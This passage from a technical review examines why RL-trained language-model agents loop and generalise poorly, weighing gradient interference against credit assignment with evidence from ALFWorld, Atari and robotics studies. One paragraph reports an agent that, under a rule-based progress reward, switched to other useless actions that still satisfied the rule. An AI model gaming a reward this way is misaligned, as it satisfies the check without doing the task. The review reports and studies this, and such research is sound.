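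### Repeated actions and the echo trap

Liu and colleagues examine bad actions in ALFWorld that involve repetition. The agent sometimes copies its previous action and sometimes gets stuck repeating a sequence of actions. They argue that outcome rewards should have removed this behavior, and attribute its persistence to gradient coupling.

The softmax function is another possible explanation. When training lowers the probability of one bad action, the lost probability must go to other actions, possibly including another bad one. According to Theorem 3.2 in the first version of their paper, this redistribution is not enough to explain the problem, because the good actions should still gain probability overall.

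A small calculation supports the theorem but also shows its limit. Suppose an agent chooses a common bad action 80 per cent of the time, a rare bad action 5 per cent and a good action 15 per cent. Each action has its own adjustable score, and both bad actions carry the same risk. The expected update lowers the probability of the common bad action and raises the probability of the other two. The good action's log-probability rises about three times as fast as the rare bad action's, and the total probability of a bad action falls. A bad action can therefore become more common for a while without any influence from other states. A later section covers a stronger form of this effect, in which penalties reduce the probability of correct responses.

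Liu and colleagues also find that the agent repeats itself less often when they train it to classify actions as good or bad. However, one of their labelling rules marks an action as probably bad if the same observation comes up again later. The agent therefore learns fairly directly from the labels that going round in circles is wrong, and it might stop for that reason whether or not the interference between its gradients changes.

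Other work confirms that the habit is common. Fan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld with GRPO and with the step-level method GiGPO, and the agents from both methods returned to old locations far more often than they went to new ones. In one task, the agent had to put a hot cup in a cabinet. The GiGPO agent visited six places, then moved among them until its 50 steps ran out. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a revisit rate of 31.5 per cent for a GiGPO agent that succeeds on 89.1 per cent of tasks, compared with 18.9 per cent for a newer agent that succeeds on 95.3 per cent. Some of these revisits must be sensible, since an agent may need to go back to a fridge it has already opened.

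Forgetting may partly explain why an agent that sees only its last few steps returns to places it has already been, but it can't be the whole explanation. When Fan and colleagues kept the prompts the same and added a reward for useful steps, the resulting agent went to new places more often than old ones.

Repeated commands are different from the "echo trap", a term *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced for repetitive reasoning. Early in training, its agents reasoned about a simple gambling task in varied ways. Later they gave nearly the same argument each time, and performance eventually collapsed. The variation in rewards within a group often dropped well before the collapse. In Frozen Lake, a game about crossing slippery ice, this variation fell sharply at update 40 under PPO, but the average reward held up until update 90. PPO is a training method that uses a second network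 to estimate advantages.

Wang and colleagues suspect that training amplifies reasoning shortcuts that happened to earn rewards. They delayed the collapse in Frozen Lake from update 100 to update 140 by keeping only the 75 per cent of tasks with the most varied rewards, and prevented it by keeping only 50 per cent. They suggest that such games are prone to collapse when similar attempts dominate a batch. This would make sense if similar attempts reinforce one another's wording through shared gradients, but their indicators (rewards, entropy and gradient size) don't measure how one attempt affects another. A policy that becomes too certain too soon could produce the same pattern.

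### The credit-assignment explanation

The rival explanation is the equal credit that GRPO gives to every action in an attempt. Zhang and colleagues write that training only for final success often reinforces flawed or inefficient reasoning. Their method, RLVMR, has the agent tag the kind of reasoning it is doing and rewards tagged steps that pass programmed checks. They report fewer redundant actions and better recovery from errors.

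GiGPO, Feng and colleagues' method, instead compares actions taken from the same state. It searches a group of attempts for states that recur, such as a page of search results, and scores each action there by the reward that eventually followed, discounted for delay. In their WebShop illustration, the agent opens the wrong product in one attempt, goes back, opens the right one and succeeds. In another attempt, it clicks to the next page of results and fails. GiGPO scores opening the right product highest, opening the wrong product second and clicking to the next page lowest.

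This ranking is better than equal credit, but clicking the wrong product can still score above the group average. Suppose the discount is 0.9 per step and the successful attempt buys the product immediately after opening it. The right click then scores 0.9, the wrong click 0.729 and the next-page click 0. If these three actions are the whole group, their mean is 0.543 and the wrong click gets an advantage of +0.186. GiGPO still improved on GRPO by more than 12 percentage points on ALFWorld and more than 9 on WebShop.

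The more recent *RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) merges matching states from different attempts into a graph, finds the shortest observed route from each state to success, and rewards actions that shorten the remaining route. With a discount of 0.9, moving from three steps away to two earns 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.081, even if that attempt later fails, as long as another attempt found the rest of the route. Moving from three steps away to four earns −0.073. An action that leaves the agent in the same state earns nothing, so it ranks below one that makes progress.

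With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RewardFlow succeeded on 66.1 per cent of ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms, against 46.9 per cent for GiGPO and 34.6 per cent for GRPO. Part of its advantage over GiGPO comes from how RewardFlow matches states and discards invalid actions. In a separate test with a 3-billion-parameter model, adding this preprocessing to GiGPO raised its success rate from 75.2 to 78.6 per cent, while RewardFlow reached 82.8 per cent.

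Lemma 3.1 is a reasonable response to the simplest version of the credit explanation because it includes a bad step's failures as well as its successes, but the response has three gaps.

The lemma is about averages, but an agent learns from samples. In the example with *q* = 0.5, 30 per cent of the mistakes received positive credit. These errors average out over many updates, but a rare action in a small batch may get the wrong signal several times in a row. Step-level methods reduce this noise.

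The assumption that every attempt reaches the same decision often fails too. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40 per cent of attempts overall. Once it has found the apple, it succeeds 80 per cent of the time if it goes straight to the microwave and 75 per cent if it examines the apple first. Examining the apple is the worse choice, yet its expected advantage is +0.35, because only attempts that are already going well reach that decision. Going straight to the microwave gets +0.40, so the average update still favours the better action. But the difference is only 0.05, and the agent has to detect it amid much larger swings in reward.

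The third gap is the most serious for repeated actions. The penalty is proportional to *r*, and one needless look into a drawer may add almost no risk of failure when the agent has 30 or 50 steps. An outcome reward then gives the agent hardly any reason to stop. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in agents that answer questions by searching the web. At each of 294 states, they resampled the agent's action, let the rest of the attempt proceed deterministically, and recorded how much the final reward varied. The reward barely changed at more than half of the states, and its standard deviation exceeded 0.4 at only about 10 per cent. The agent may nearly always do the same thing at some of the states where the reward barely changed, so the test cannot show that every alternative action was harmless.

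### Telling the two explanations apart

The explanations are compatible, and they are most likely to act together when an action's *r* is small. The penalty on a mistake that adds a 40 per cent risk can withstand any constant push up to 0.1, but if the mistake adds only 2 per cent, a push above 0.005 overwhelms the penalty. Poor credit assignment leaves the agent with little reason to drop the action, and a slight leak from other states is then enough to make the action habitual.

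For the same reason, the success of a step-level reward doesn't reveal what caused the habit. Fan and colleagues use a general-purpose model to judge, yes or no, whether each step made progress. In ALFWorld, repeats and unnecessary returns do not count as progress. Adding these scores to GRPO's advantages raised success in unfamiliar rooms from 63.7 to 92.9 per cent, and the agents largely stopped circling. But an explicit penalty for circling works like a larger *r*. It would help whether the original penalty was too weak or the penalty was adequate and the leak was too strong.

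Their failed variants replaced the model's judgement with a simple rule that gave no credit to steps that were invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result. The agent soon stopped taking actions that had no effect, but it spent more of its time looking around, checking its inventory and examining objects. After 60 rounds of training it solved 11.4 per cent of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1 per cent for plain GRPO, although each figure comes from a single run. The agent had found other useless actions that satisfied the rule, so the flawed reward explains the failure without gradient interference.

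On WebShop, the model's scores caused a different problem. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases scored low and searches scored high. When Fan and colleagues compared all steps with one common average, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. Because the agent uses the same network on every page, the low scores for buying wrong products may have also discouraged it from buying the right one. That would be interference even though each step received its own credit. Another possible explanation is that the scoring model rated searches too highly everywhere. Fan and colleagues solved the problem by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases.

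A direct test would measure how an update changes the probability of one bad action. The experimenter would make two copies of the agent and update one using only actions from the state where the mistake occurs, and the other using only the rest of the batch. If the credit is at fault, the first update should raise the mistake's probability, or at least not lower it. If interference is at fault, the first update should lower the probability, and the second should raise it by more than the first lowers it. The experimenter would have to average over many batches, because any single batch might credit the mistake by chance. In their one-step experiment, Liu and colleagues did not compare the shift in an action's probability with the penalty the action receives in its own state.

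A second experiment could correct the credit without changing the interference. Shen and colleagues' resampling procedure estimates how much the choice at a state matters, and the same idea could be used to estimate the value of each action by taking it and seeing how the attempt ends. *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Meng, 2026) finds that most step-level rewards favour steps that look like checking or reflection without testing whether they contribute to success. Estimating values from outcomes would avoid this weakness. If an agent trained on these values still looped in states where it could tell it was looping, bad credit would no longer be a good explanation.

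Liu and colleagues argue that the two problems are separate because adding their classification task to GiGPO or RLVMR improves results further. But the task also gives the agent new information about which steps are bad, some of it from DeepSeek-V3's judgements. The improvement could therefore come from better credit assignment as well as from weaker interference.

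## Interference in game-playing and control agents

Researchers studied interference in bandit problems, simple control tasks and Atari games well before language models were used as agents. Their networks were small enough to analyse exactly or train hundreds of times, so they could run experiments that still require too much compute in ALFWorld.

### When one task has to wait for another

In the kitchen example, training on heating and cooling together slowed learning but caused no lasting error. The delay can be far longer than that example suggests. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) attribute this to reinforcement learning agents collecting little useful data about tasks they are bad at.

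Their test problem is a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees a context, picks one action, receives a reward and starts again. As in the earlier example, the two contexts are heating and cooling, and the two actions are choosing the microwave and choosing the fridge. The reward is 1 for the microwave when heating or the fridge when cooling, and 0 otherwise. The policy has one weight for each context and a shared bias that favours the same appliance in both. The contexts can affect each other only through this bias.

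Let *J*<sub>1</sub> be the probability of choosing correctly when heating, and *J*<sub>2</sub> the probability of choosing correctly when cooling. Schaul and colleagues measure interference as the cosine of the angle between the gradients of these two probabilities, *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub>:

$$\rho = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{|g_1| \, |g_2|}$$

Because these are gradients of performance, a negative cosine always means that improving one task harms the other. In the bandit, the gradients point along (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1), so the cosine is −½ for every policy.

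Write *u* for *J*(1 − *J*), the factor that also set the strength of the penalty on a mistake in the previous section. As there, it peaks at a probability of 50 per cent and falls to zero at the extremes. With small steps along the exact policy gradient, performance at cooling changes at the rate

$$\frac{dJ_2}{dt} = 2u_2^2 - u_1 u_2$$

The first term comes from practising cooling and the second from practising heating. Suppose the agent is right 50 per cent of the time when heating and 10 per cent when cooling. Then *u*<sub>1</sub> is 0.25 and *u*<sub>2</sub> is 0.09. Heating improves at a rate of 0.1025, while cooling gets worse at a rate of 0.0063, even though the agent practises both equally.

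Schaul and colleagues call this pattern *winner-take-all*. It occurs whenever one task's *u* is less than half the other's. If both success rates start near zero and all ratios between them are about equally likely, the chance of starting where this pattern occurs is over 50 per cent.

Cooling can recover once the agent has mastered heating, because the heating gradient then vanishes. But by then the agent rarely tries the fridge, and so rarely earns a reward for it. With heating at 99 per cent and cooling at 1 per cent, total performance improves about 640 times more slowly than when both are at 50 per cent, which produces a long plateau in the learning curve.

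The plateau occurs only when there is interference and the training data depend on the agent's own choices. If each context has separate weights, the winner-take-all regions disappear. In supervised learning, where a teacher always supplies the right action, the gradient cosine is still −½ but there are no plateaus. From the same starting point of 50 and 10 per cent, a supervised update would improve both tasks, with cooling improving faster than heating. We therefore cannot predict from the cosine alone whether learning will stall.

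In simulations that began with low success rates, about a fifth of the runs passed through a plateau where the rate of improvement fell to one hundred-thousandth or less. With eight contexts, agents typically learned about three together and the rest one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. Random exploration helps because an agent that takes even 10 per cent of its actions at random keeps learning something about a context it almost always gets wrong.

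The analysis uses plain policy gradients. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would weaken the effect, because it gives more weight to tasks with low success rates. With a 50 per cent success rate on heating and very large groups of attempts, cooling would get worse only if its success rate were below about 7 per cent, compared with 15 per cent under plain policy gradients. Groups of realistic size offer less protection, because at a success rate of 7 per cent, more than half of all groups of eight contain no success and the agent learns nothing from them.

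It is less clear how often this happens outside bandits. Schaul and colleagues suggest that plateaus in Atari games may come from interference between skills, such as eating pellets and avoiding ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, but they do not test this. They also note that many agents in complex environments show no plateaus.

### Too little influence between states

Bootstrapping means training a network's prediction for one state towards a target that includes the network's own prediction for the next state. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does this, and so does DQN, the best-known Atari agent. DQN predicts the future reward of each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction.

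When a network is trained by TD learning, an update for one state tends to change its outputs for other states too little. Bengio and colleagues found signs of this in agents that move a small window to reveal parts of an image and have 20 steps to classify it. The task let them compare reinforcement learning with ordinary classification on the same images. They use "interference" for both helpful and harmful effects. Their main measure here is the inner product of the network's output gradients for two inputs, which reflects how strongly the inputs influence each other, regardless of whether the influence helps.

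Low inner products were associated with a small gap between training and test performance in the classifiers, but with a large gap in TD agents that had enough training data, which suggests that those agents' networks had memorised their training images. The TD trend was much weaker when Bengio and colleagues pooled results from training sets of different sizes. Agents trained with policy gradients showed no consistent relationship, so the finding may not extend beyond TD learning.

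In three Atari games, Bengio and colleagues updated a network on one moment of play and measured how its error changed at moments shortly before and after. When the network learned from an expert agent's fixed predictions, the update also reduced the error at these nearby moments. With Q-learning, the bootstrapped method that DQN uses, this effect was more than ten times smaller.

Their explanation is that bootstrapped targets are often inconsistent from one state to the next. Suppose there are no rewards and a network's predictions for six successive states are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Each prediction is one below its target, so raising one tends to correct the others too. If the predictions are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors are just as large but alternate in sign, so an update that helps half the states harms the other half. In Ms. Pac-Man, networks performed much worse when updates for one state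 strongly affected others and the errors also changed sign often. A network that behaves more like a lookup table avoids this harm but generalises less.

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) add a mathematical reason. They split a value function's error into components, some of which are nearly constant across the environment while others change sharply from one state to the next. When the values are stored in a table, a component shrinks at the rate 1 − γλ, where γ is the discount factor and λ is an eigenvalue that measures how smooth the component is. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant error (λ = 1) shrinks at a rate of 0.01, and an error that flips sign at every step (λ = −1) shrinks at a rate of 1.99, about 200 times as fast. Training on the rewards that followed, without bootstrapping, would shrink both at the same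 rate.

TD learning therefore fits sharp local differences in value long before the overall level, and Lyle and colleagues argue that this pushes a network towards representations in which an update for one state has little effect on others. In games with frequent rewards, their TD-trained networks generalised less between states than randomly initialised networks did, but in networks trained with policy gradients, an update for one state strongly affected the policy in others. Training a new network to copy the finished TD policy, without bootstrapping, improved performance on unfamiliar levels of the ProcGen games.

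GRPO is a policy-gradient method and does not bootstrap, so language-model agents trained with it probably resemble the networks in which updates spread widely. The comparison is loose because Lyle and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, while a language model starts with representations learned from text. Still, the TD results support the earlier point that removing all influence between states would also remove its benefits. It is more useful to reduce only the influence between states that call for different actions.

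### Measuring the damage an update does

An inner product predicts the effect of a small update. Another way to measure interference is to make the update and check whether the agent got worse. A University of Alberta group, separate from the one that ran the ALFWorld experiments, developed two measures of this kind.

*Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (Liu, White and colleagues, 2020) includes an experiment in Two-Rooms, an environment where the agent has to move up and to the right in one room, and down and to the left in the other. The agent can always see which room it is in. It trained for 10,000 steps in the first room and 70,000 in the second, then went back to the first.

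An agent using tile coding, a fixed representation with separate features for each room, showed no interference between the rooms. A DQN agent trained with the Adam optimiser relearned the first room more slowly than it had learned it from scratch, and one trained with RMSProp never recovered the best policy. Both DQN agents had enough information to tell the rooms apart. The damage built up while they trained only in the second room, much as it did in the kitchen example when the agent practised heating but never cooling.

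For this measure, interference is the average fall in expected future reward after an update:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[ Q^{\pi_t}(s,a) - Q^{\pi_{t+1}}(s,a) \big]$$

Here *Q*<sup>π</sup>(*s*, *a*) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following policy π, and the average runs over a chosen set of states and actions. A negative value means the agent improved. Because improvements and losses would cancel in an average over time, the paper reports the mean of the worst 10 per cent of updates. Agents with higher scores on this measure tended to earn less reward and to be less stable in both Two-Rooms and Cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole.

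Updates to the last layer caused significantly more interference than updates to the layers below it. This somewhat supports analyses of language models that consider only the last layer, although these networks were tiny and predicted values rather than words.

Measuring expected return requires running the policy many times before and after each update. The group's later paper, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, offers a cheaper measure. The agent keeps its policy fixed for a while and updates only its value predictions. After each update, the researchers recompute the errors on *B* stored transitions:

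$$\text{interference} \approx \max\Big(0, \; \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \big[ \delta_i(\theta_{t+1})^2 - \delta_i(\theta_t)^2 \big] \Big)$$

where δ<sub>*i*</sub> is the TD error, the difference between the bootstrapped target and the prediction for transition *i*.

For an update on a single transition, a first-order expansion of the term in square brackets gives −α times the inner product of the gradients of the squared errors on the training transition and on transition *i*. Gradient alignment therefore approximates the error-based measure. The paper gives three reasons to prefer the error-based measure. It remains accurate when steps are large, it needs only forward passes through the network, and training a network to align its gradients worked less well than training it to keep these errors low.

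The researchers tested whether the measure tracks performance by training 720 agents on Cart-pole and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-link arm. They varied the network size, memory size and number of updates between policy changes. They defined degradation as the gap between an agent's best performance so far and its current performance, again averaged over the worst 10 per cent of cases. Interference and degradation were strongly correlated in the 360 agents that used a target network, an older copy of the network that keeps the targets steady. Many of the agents without one learned so poorly that they had little knowledge for interference to damage. Agents with larger hidden layers tended to have more interference and degradation.

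The two papers report conflicting effects of target networks on interference. In the 2020 experiments, target networks increased interference in Cart-pole and reduced it in Two-Rooms. In the 2023 experiments, they reduced it in both Cart-pole and Acrobot. The 2023 experiments used a different measure of interference and agents that kept their policy fixed between rounds, and either change might explain the conflicting Cart-pole results.

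The 2023 paper's remedy is a form of meta-learning called *online-aware* training. This method looks for parameters that will still have a low error after several more updates, whereas ordinary training lowers the current error. In the version that worked best, the algorithm makes several ordinary updates on random batches and then moves the original parameters part of the way towards the result. Over 30 runs on each task without target networks, this substantially reduced interference and degradation and raised the reward. Using batches 10 to 40 times larger helped far less and sometimes increased interference.

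Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not carefully control for exploration or for the mix of stored data, so some of the improvement may have other causes. The measure also averages over transitions before it discards negative values, so gains on some transitions can hide damage on others. If an update lowers the squared error by 2 on half the transitions and raises it by 1 on the other half, the measured interference is zero. The measure is useful for judging whether learning is regressing overall, but it could miss damage to one particular action. The paper also defines the change for a single state and action, which would reveal such damage.

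Agents trained with GRPO make no value predictions, so they have no TD errors to compare. The closest equivalent for them is the before-and-after comparison of action probabilities described earlier.

### One update, many changed decisions

A single update can change an agent's choices in many states. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often an update changed the greedy action, the one with the highest predicted value. In a typical DQN run on Atari, one update changed it in about 10 per cent of states, although each update used a batch of only 32 stored transitions. R2D2, an agent with a different network, optimiser and batch size, averaged about 6 per cent.

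The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10 per cent of states. The median guess was 1,000. At the measured rate, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its greedy action in the average state about a million times.

Many of these changes do no harm. In Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5 per cent of states per update after performance had levelled off at an arguably optimal level. If two actions have predicted values of 1.00 and 0.99, a tiny shift can reverse their order with almost no effect on performance. An algorithm that widens the gap between the best action and the rest reduced churn substantially. Still, Schaul and colleagues found that most switches were between actions with different effects in the game, rather than between equivalent ones such as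 two buttons that both do nothing.

They also tested several possible causes. Churn stayed high when they kept the training data fixed, and when they replaced bootstrapped targets with the rewards that actually followed. It fell sharply when they trained only a linear function instead of a deep network. They concluded that churn most likely comes from noisy updates to a network in which every update can affect every state. This fits the influence formula, but they did not measure gradient inner products, so the link is indirect.

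Reducing churn can hurt exploration. Atari agents usually take a small share of random actions to discover better strategies. Many of the agents learned well without random actions, apparently because the greedy policy changed constantly and gave them enough variety. When an agent instead acted with a copy of its network that was refreshed only every 7,500 updates, performance sometimes fell even with random actions, and without them it collapsed in most games.

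However, an agent seems to need far less churn than it produces. The agent kept most of the benefit when the copy was at most about 1,000 updates old. It may therefore be possible to reduce churn without losing most of the benefit, and a later section covers methods for doing so.

The 10 per cent figure should not be applied to language-model agents. DQN takes whichever action scores highest, so a tiny change in scores can switch its choice. A language model normally samples from its probabilities, so the same change would barely alter how often it picks each action. Sampling also varies its actions without churn, so churn probably adds less to its exploration. Schaul and colleagues expected less churn in agents with explicit action probabilities, though one of their preliminary results suggested that churn may be high in some of these agents too.

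### Tasks that agree at the start and conflict later

Many of these measures average over states or whole tasks. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026), a robotics study, shows how much such an average can hide. The study starts with a robot policy trained on demonstrations and keeps it frozen. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a second network, the editor, which corrects the actions the policy proposes. One editor serves many tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated household jobs for a robot arm.

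Two of the tasks are to put a red mug on the left plate and to put it on the right plate. For a fixed editor, Huang and colleagues computed the gradient of the part of its objective that favours actions with higher predicted reward, using observations from the start and the middle of expert demonstrations separately. The gradients for the two tasks had an average cosine of +0.278 at the start and −0.333 at the midpoint.

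The likely reason is that both tasks begin by reaching for the same mug, and the arm has to go left or right only later. Training on one task may therefore help the other early in the episode and harm it later, even though a simple average of the two cosines, about −0.03, would suggest that the tasks hardly affect each other. An agent in ALFWorld could face the same situation, since heating and cooling an apple both begin with finding it.

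The cosine was positive at the start in all four separate sets of demonstrations, so this result does not depend on a few unusual examples. But it comes from one editor at one point in training, and Huang and colleagues calculated the gradients before the optimiser rescaled them. They did not test how a training step on one mug task affected the other.

Averages over many tasks can also hide conflict between particular pairs. For an editor trained on 112 tasks, the mean cosine over all 6,216 pairs of tasks was −0.0002, and almost exactly half the pairs were negative, which resembles random noise. But when the researchers repeated the measurement four times with fresh samples, 745 pairs were negative every time and another 745 were positive every time. When they shuffled the task labels, about 380 pairs on average were consistently negative, and never more than 433. This suggests that some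 pairs of tasks persistently conflicted while others persistently aligned, and these effects cancelled out in the mean.

The training objective also affects how often gradients conflict. Some of the editors are also penalized for straying from the frozen policy's actions. In one editor trained on 16 tasks, 51 of the 120 pairs of tasks had conflicting gradients for predicted reward alone, but only one pair did when the penalty was included. The penalty pulls the editor towards the frozen policy on every task, which can make the tasks' gradients agree even if different actions earn more reward in each.

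The study also tested the robot on 18 tasks that the editor had never practised. The frozen policy alone succeeded on 23.3 per cent of attempts. Adding an editor trained on only two other tasks cut this to 1.0 per cent, although success on those two tasks was 93.5 per cent. An editor of the same design trained on 112 tasks raised success on the unpractised tasks to 50 per cent. Lack of practice cannot by itself explain the drop to 1.0 per cent, since the robot did better with no editor. In its narrow training, the editor learned corrections that it then applied where they did harm. This is what one would expect from interference, but Huang and colleagues did not trace the failures to particular updates.

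In a further experiment, they took an editor trained on 112 tasks and continued training it only on moving a bowl onto a plate. Its success rate on 16 of the earlier tasks fell from 92.5 to 7.5 per cent, even though they had frozen the part of the network that processes images. In this single run, changing the layers that choose the correction was enough to overwrite the earlier skills.

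## Evidence from language-model agents and mathematical reasoning

Results from small control networks may not carry over to language models, so researchers have to measure separately how much an update for one state changes a language model's behaviour in other states. The most direct measurements in agents come from Liu and colleagues, who proposed gradient coupling as the reason agents fail on unseen tasks.

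### Gradient similarity in agents

They began with a small experiment in ALFWorld. They selected pairs of samples from recorded interactions, where each sample was a prompt and an output. They took one gradient step on the first sample and measured the change in the log-probability of the second. They plotted the results on a grid of available actions, with the trained action on one axis and the measured action on the other. Training on one action noticeably changed the probabilities of others.

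Some change is almost inevitable, so how often the change favours a wrong action matters more. The experiment also trains on one sample alone, whereas in a GRPO update the effects of the rewarded and penalised attempts can partly cancel.

Liu and colleagues then compared gradients averaged over many samples. They had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt tasks and sorted its samples into four sets by outcome and by whether the task type was seen or held out. They averaged the gradient within each set and computed the cosine similarity between each seen average and each held-out average. For comparison, they did the same with MATH, a collection of competition problems, treating four subjects as seen and the other three as held out.

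| | Both successful | Both failed | One successful, one failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.17 and 0.19 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.74 and 0.83 |
| ALFWorld | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.87 and 0.90 |

The last column has two values because the successes can come from either the seen or the held-out tasks.

The ALFWorld cosines are all high, and they barely depend on the outcome. The average for pairs with different outcomes is 98 per cent of the average for pairs with the same outcome, compared with only 68 per cent in MATH, where the cosines are much lower. A step that makes successful ALFWorld outputs more likely therefore points in nearly the same direction as one that makes failed outputs more likely.

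The researchers repeated the measurement at successive checkpoints during GRPO training and found that the similarity between the gradients of good and bad samples did not fall. They conclude that coupling is much more severe in agent tasks than in mathematics, and that this helps explain why agents generalise poorly.

### How much of the similarity reaches an update

Averaged gradients can be much more similar than the gradients of individual samples. Suppose the gradients of any two samples have a cosine similarity of 0.1, because a small part is common to all of them and the rest is unrelated. If we average the gradients of ten samples in each of two sets, the unrelated parts partly cancel and the cosine similarity between the averages rises to 0.53. With 100 samples in each set, it reaches 0.92. The number of samples could therefore account for some of the difference between ALFWorld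 and MATH, since one ALFWorld episode can supply up to 30 steps and a MATH problem needs only one answer.

The common part could also be trivial. Every ALFWorld prompt uses the same template, and every output has some reasoning followed by a command. This shared format can add to the similarity while the model is still learning it. Liu and colleagues attribute the similarity to meaningful words that good and bad outputs share, such as those describing a plan. MATH problems differ from household tasks in subject, length and wording, and they also have no environment that responds, so comparing the two cannot isolate the cause.

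Much of what all the samples share should drop out of a GRPO update anyway, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, express this by subtracting the group's mean gradient *ḡ* from the gradient *g<sub>k</sub>* of each attempt, which leaves the update unchanged:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} A_k \, g_k = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} A_k \, (g_k - \bar g)$$

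Only the differences between attempts affect the update. We can apply the same idea to the cosines in the table, assuming that they compare gradients of log-probabilities, as the coupling argument requires. Let *g*<sub>+</sub> and *g*<sub>−</sub> be the average gradients for successes and failures on seen tasks, and let *h*<sub>+</sub> and *h*<sub>−</sub> be the same for held-out tasks. An update along *g*<sub>+</sub> − *g*<sub>−</sub> favours successes over failures on the seen tasks. Its effect on the same preference in the held-out tasks is proportional to

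$$\langle g_+ - g_-, \, h_+ - h_- \rangle = \langle g_+, h_+ \rangle + \langle g_-, h_- \rangle - \langle g_+, h_- \rangle - \langle g_-, h_+ \rangle$$

If all four averages have a length of 1, this comes to 0.89 + 0.91 − 0.90 − 0.87 = 0.03 for ALFWorld. The same calculation gives 0.08 for ScienceWorld and 0.17 for MATH. These positive values suggest that, on average, learning the seen tasks makes the model slightly better at choosing between good and bad outputs on the held-out ones. This positive transfer is weakest in ALFWorld.

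This estimate is rough. Because the table's values are rounded, the ALFWorld figure could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.05, and it could be negative if the gradients differ in length. The shared part also doesn't cancel perfectly in an agent. A failed attempt may run to the 30-step limit while a successful one ends after ten, so the failure can contribute three times as many copies of whatever the steps have in common. An average can also hide harm to a particular action, as it did with the robot's mugs. Even so, the estimate suggests a more modest reading of the table, in which practice at some ALFWorld task types does little to teach the model which outputs are good in others.

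Zhu and colleagues also use the cancellation to limit how much two tasks can interfere. GRPO scales the advantages so that their squares average 1, so the update for a group cannot be longer than the root-mean-square length of the differences *g<sub>k</sub>* − *ḡ*. If *V<sub>i</sub>* bounds that length for task *i*, and *V<sub>j</sub>* does so for task *j*, then

$$\big| \text{expected inner product of the two updates} \big| \le V_i V_j$$

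In supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates given answers, nothing is subtracted and the bound depends on the full length of the gradients. The measured length was about 7 for supervised training, while the differences between GRPO attempts had a length of about 0.01.

However, the bound limits learning as tightly as it limits interference. When *i* and *j* are the same task, the inner product measures how much an update helps its own task, and it cannot exceed *V<sub>i</sub>*². The bound therefore allows an update to harm another task as much as it helps its own. The bound holds even in the kitchen example, where most of the change from learning to heat food carried over to cooling.

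Zhu and colleagues argue that interference is small relative to learning by assuming that the gradient differences from separate tasks are independent, and so almost certainly nearly orthogonal in a space with so many dimensions. This is plausible for mathematics, science, logic and code, the domains they study. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each domain separately produced parameter changes with cosines of around 0.00001 between them, and training on one domain raised accuracy on the other three by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The assumption is less plausible for the heating and cooling tasks in ALFWorld. In both tasks, attempts can differ in whether the agent chose the microwave or the fridge, so the gradient differences have a common source. The near-zero cosines between whole domains are therefore compatible with the high ones within ALFWorld.

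### What happens on unseen tasks

Training made Liu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model much better at task types it had not seen. If interference had been the main effect of training on its performance there, the model would have got worse.

| | Before training | After GRPO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, seen tasks (L0) | 34.8% | 92.9% | 58.1 |
| ALFWorld, new cases of familiar types (L1) | 33.6% | 87.5% | 53.9 |
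| ALFWorld, new task types (L2) | 20.7% | 48.1% | 27.4 |
| ScienceWorld, seen tasks (L0) | 15.6% | 41.9% | 26.3 |
| ScienceWorld, new cases of familiar types (L1) | 10.9% | 36.9% | 26.0 |
| ScienceWorld, new task types (L2) | 6.3% | 27.7% | 21.4 |

Positive transfer outweighs any harm from interference to the success rate. The agent presumably learns skills that every task needs, such as searching a room and writing valid commands. Interference could still reduce the gain on new task types, or worsen performance on some tasks while others improve, but these success rates are not enough to distinguish those effects from a lack of practice.

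Before training, the model already scored 14 points lower on ALFWorld's new task types than on its seen tasks, and after training the gap was 45 points. In ScienceWorld, the gain on new types was 81 per cent of the gain on seen tasks, while in ALFWorld it was only 47 per cent, although gradient cosines are high in both environments. To test whether the cosines predict generalisation, we would need success rates from many environments, including those of a model trained on some MATH subjects and tested on others.

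The failures themselves look more like interference. In one, an agent told to cool an apple takes it to the microwave. In another, an agent trained to place one object fails to fetch the second when the instruction asks for two. Liu and colleagues take such cases as signs that the agent has memorised action sequences. But the untrained model failed on 79 per cent of the new task types, and some of its failures may have looked the same.

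Another possible cause is policy confounding, which Miguel Suau describes in his work on reinforcement learning. As an agent settles into a routine, its own behaviour can make an irrelevant detail a reliable guide to the right action. Suppose an agent in ALFWorld learns to carry food to the microwave only when the instruction is to heat it. Whenever it is then at the microwave holding food, heating is correct, so it no longer needs the instruction to choose what to do next. If it is later told to cool an apple and finds one in the microwave, it may heat the apple out of habit.

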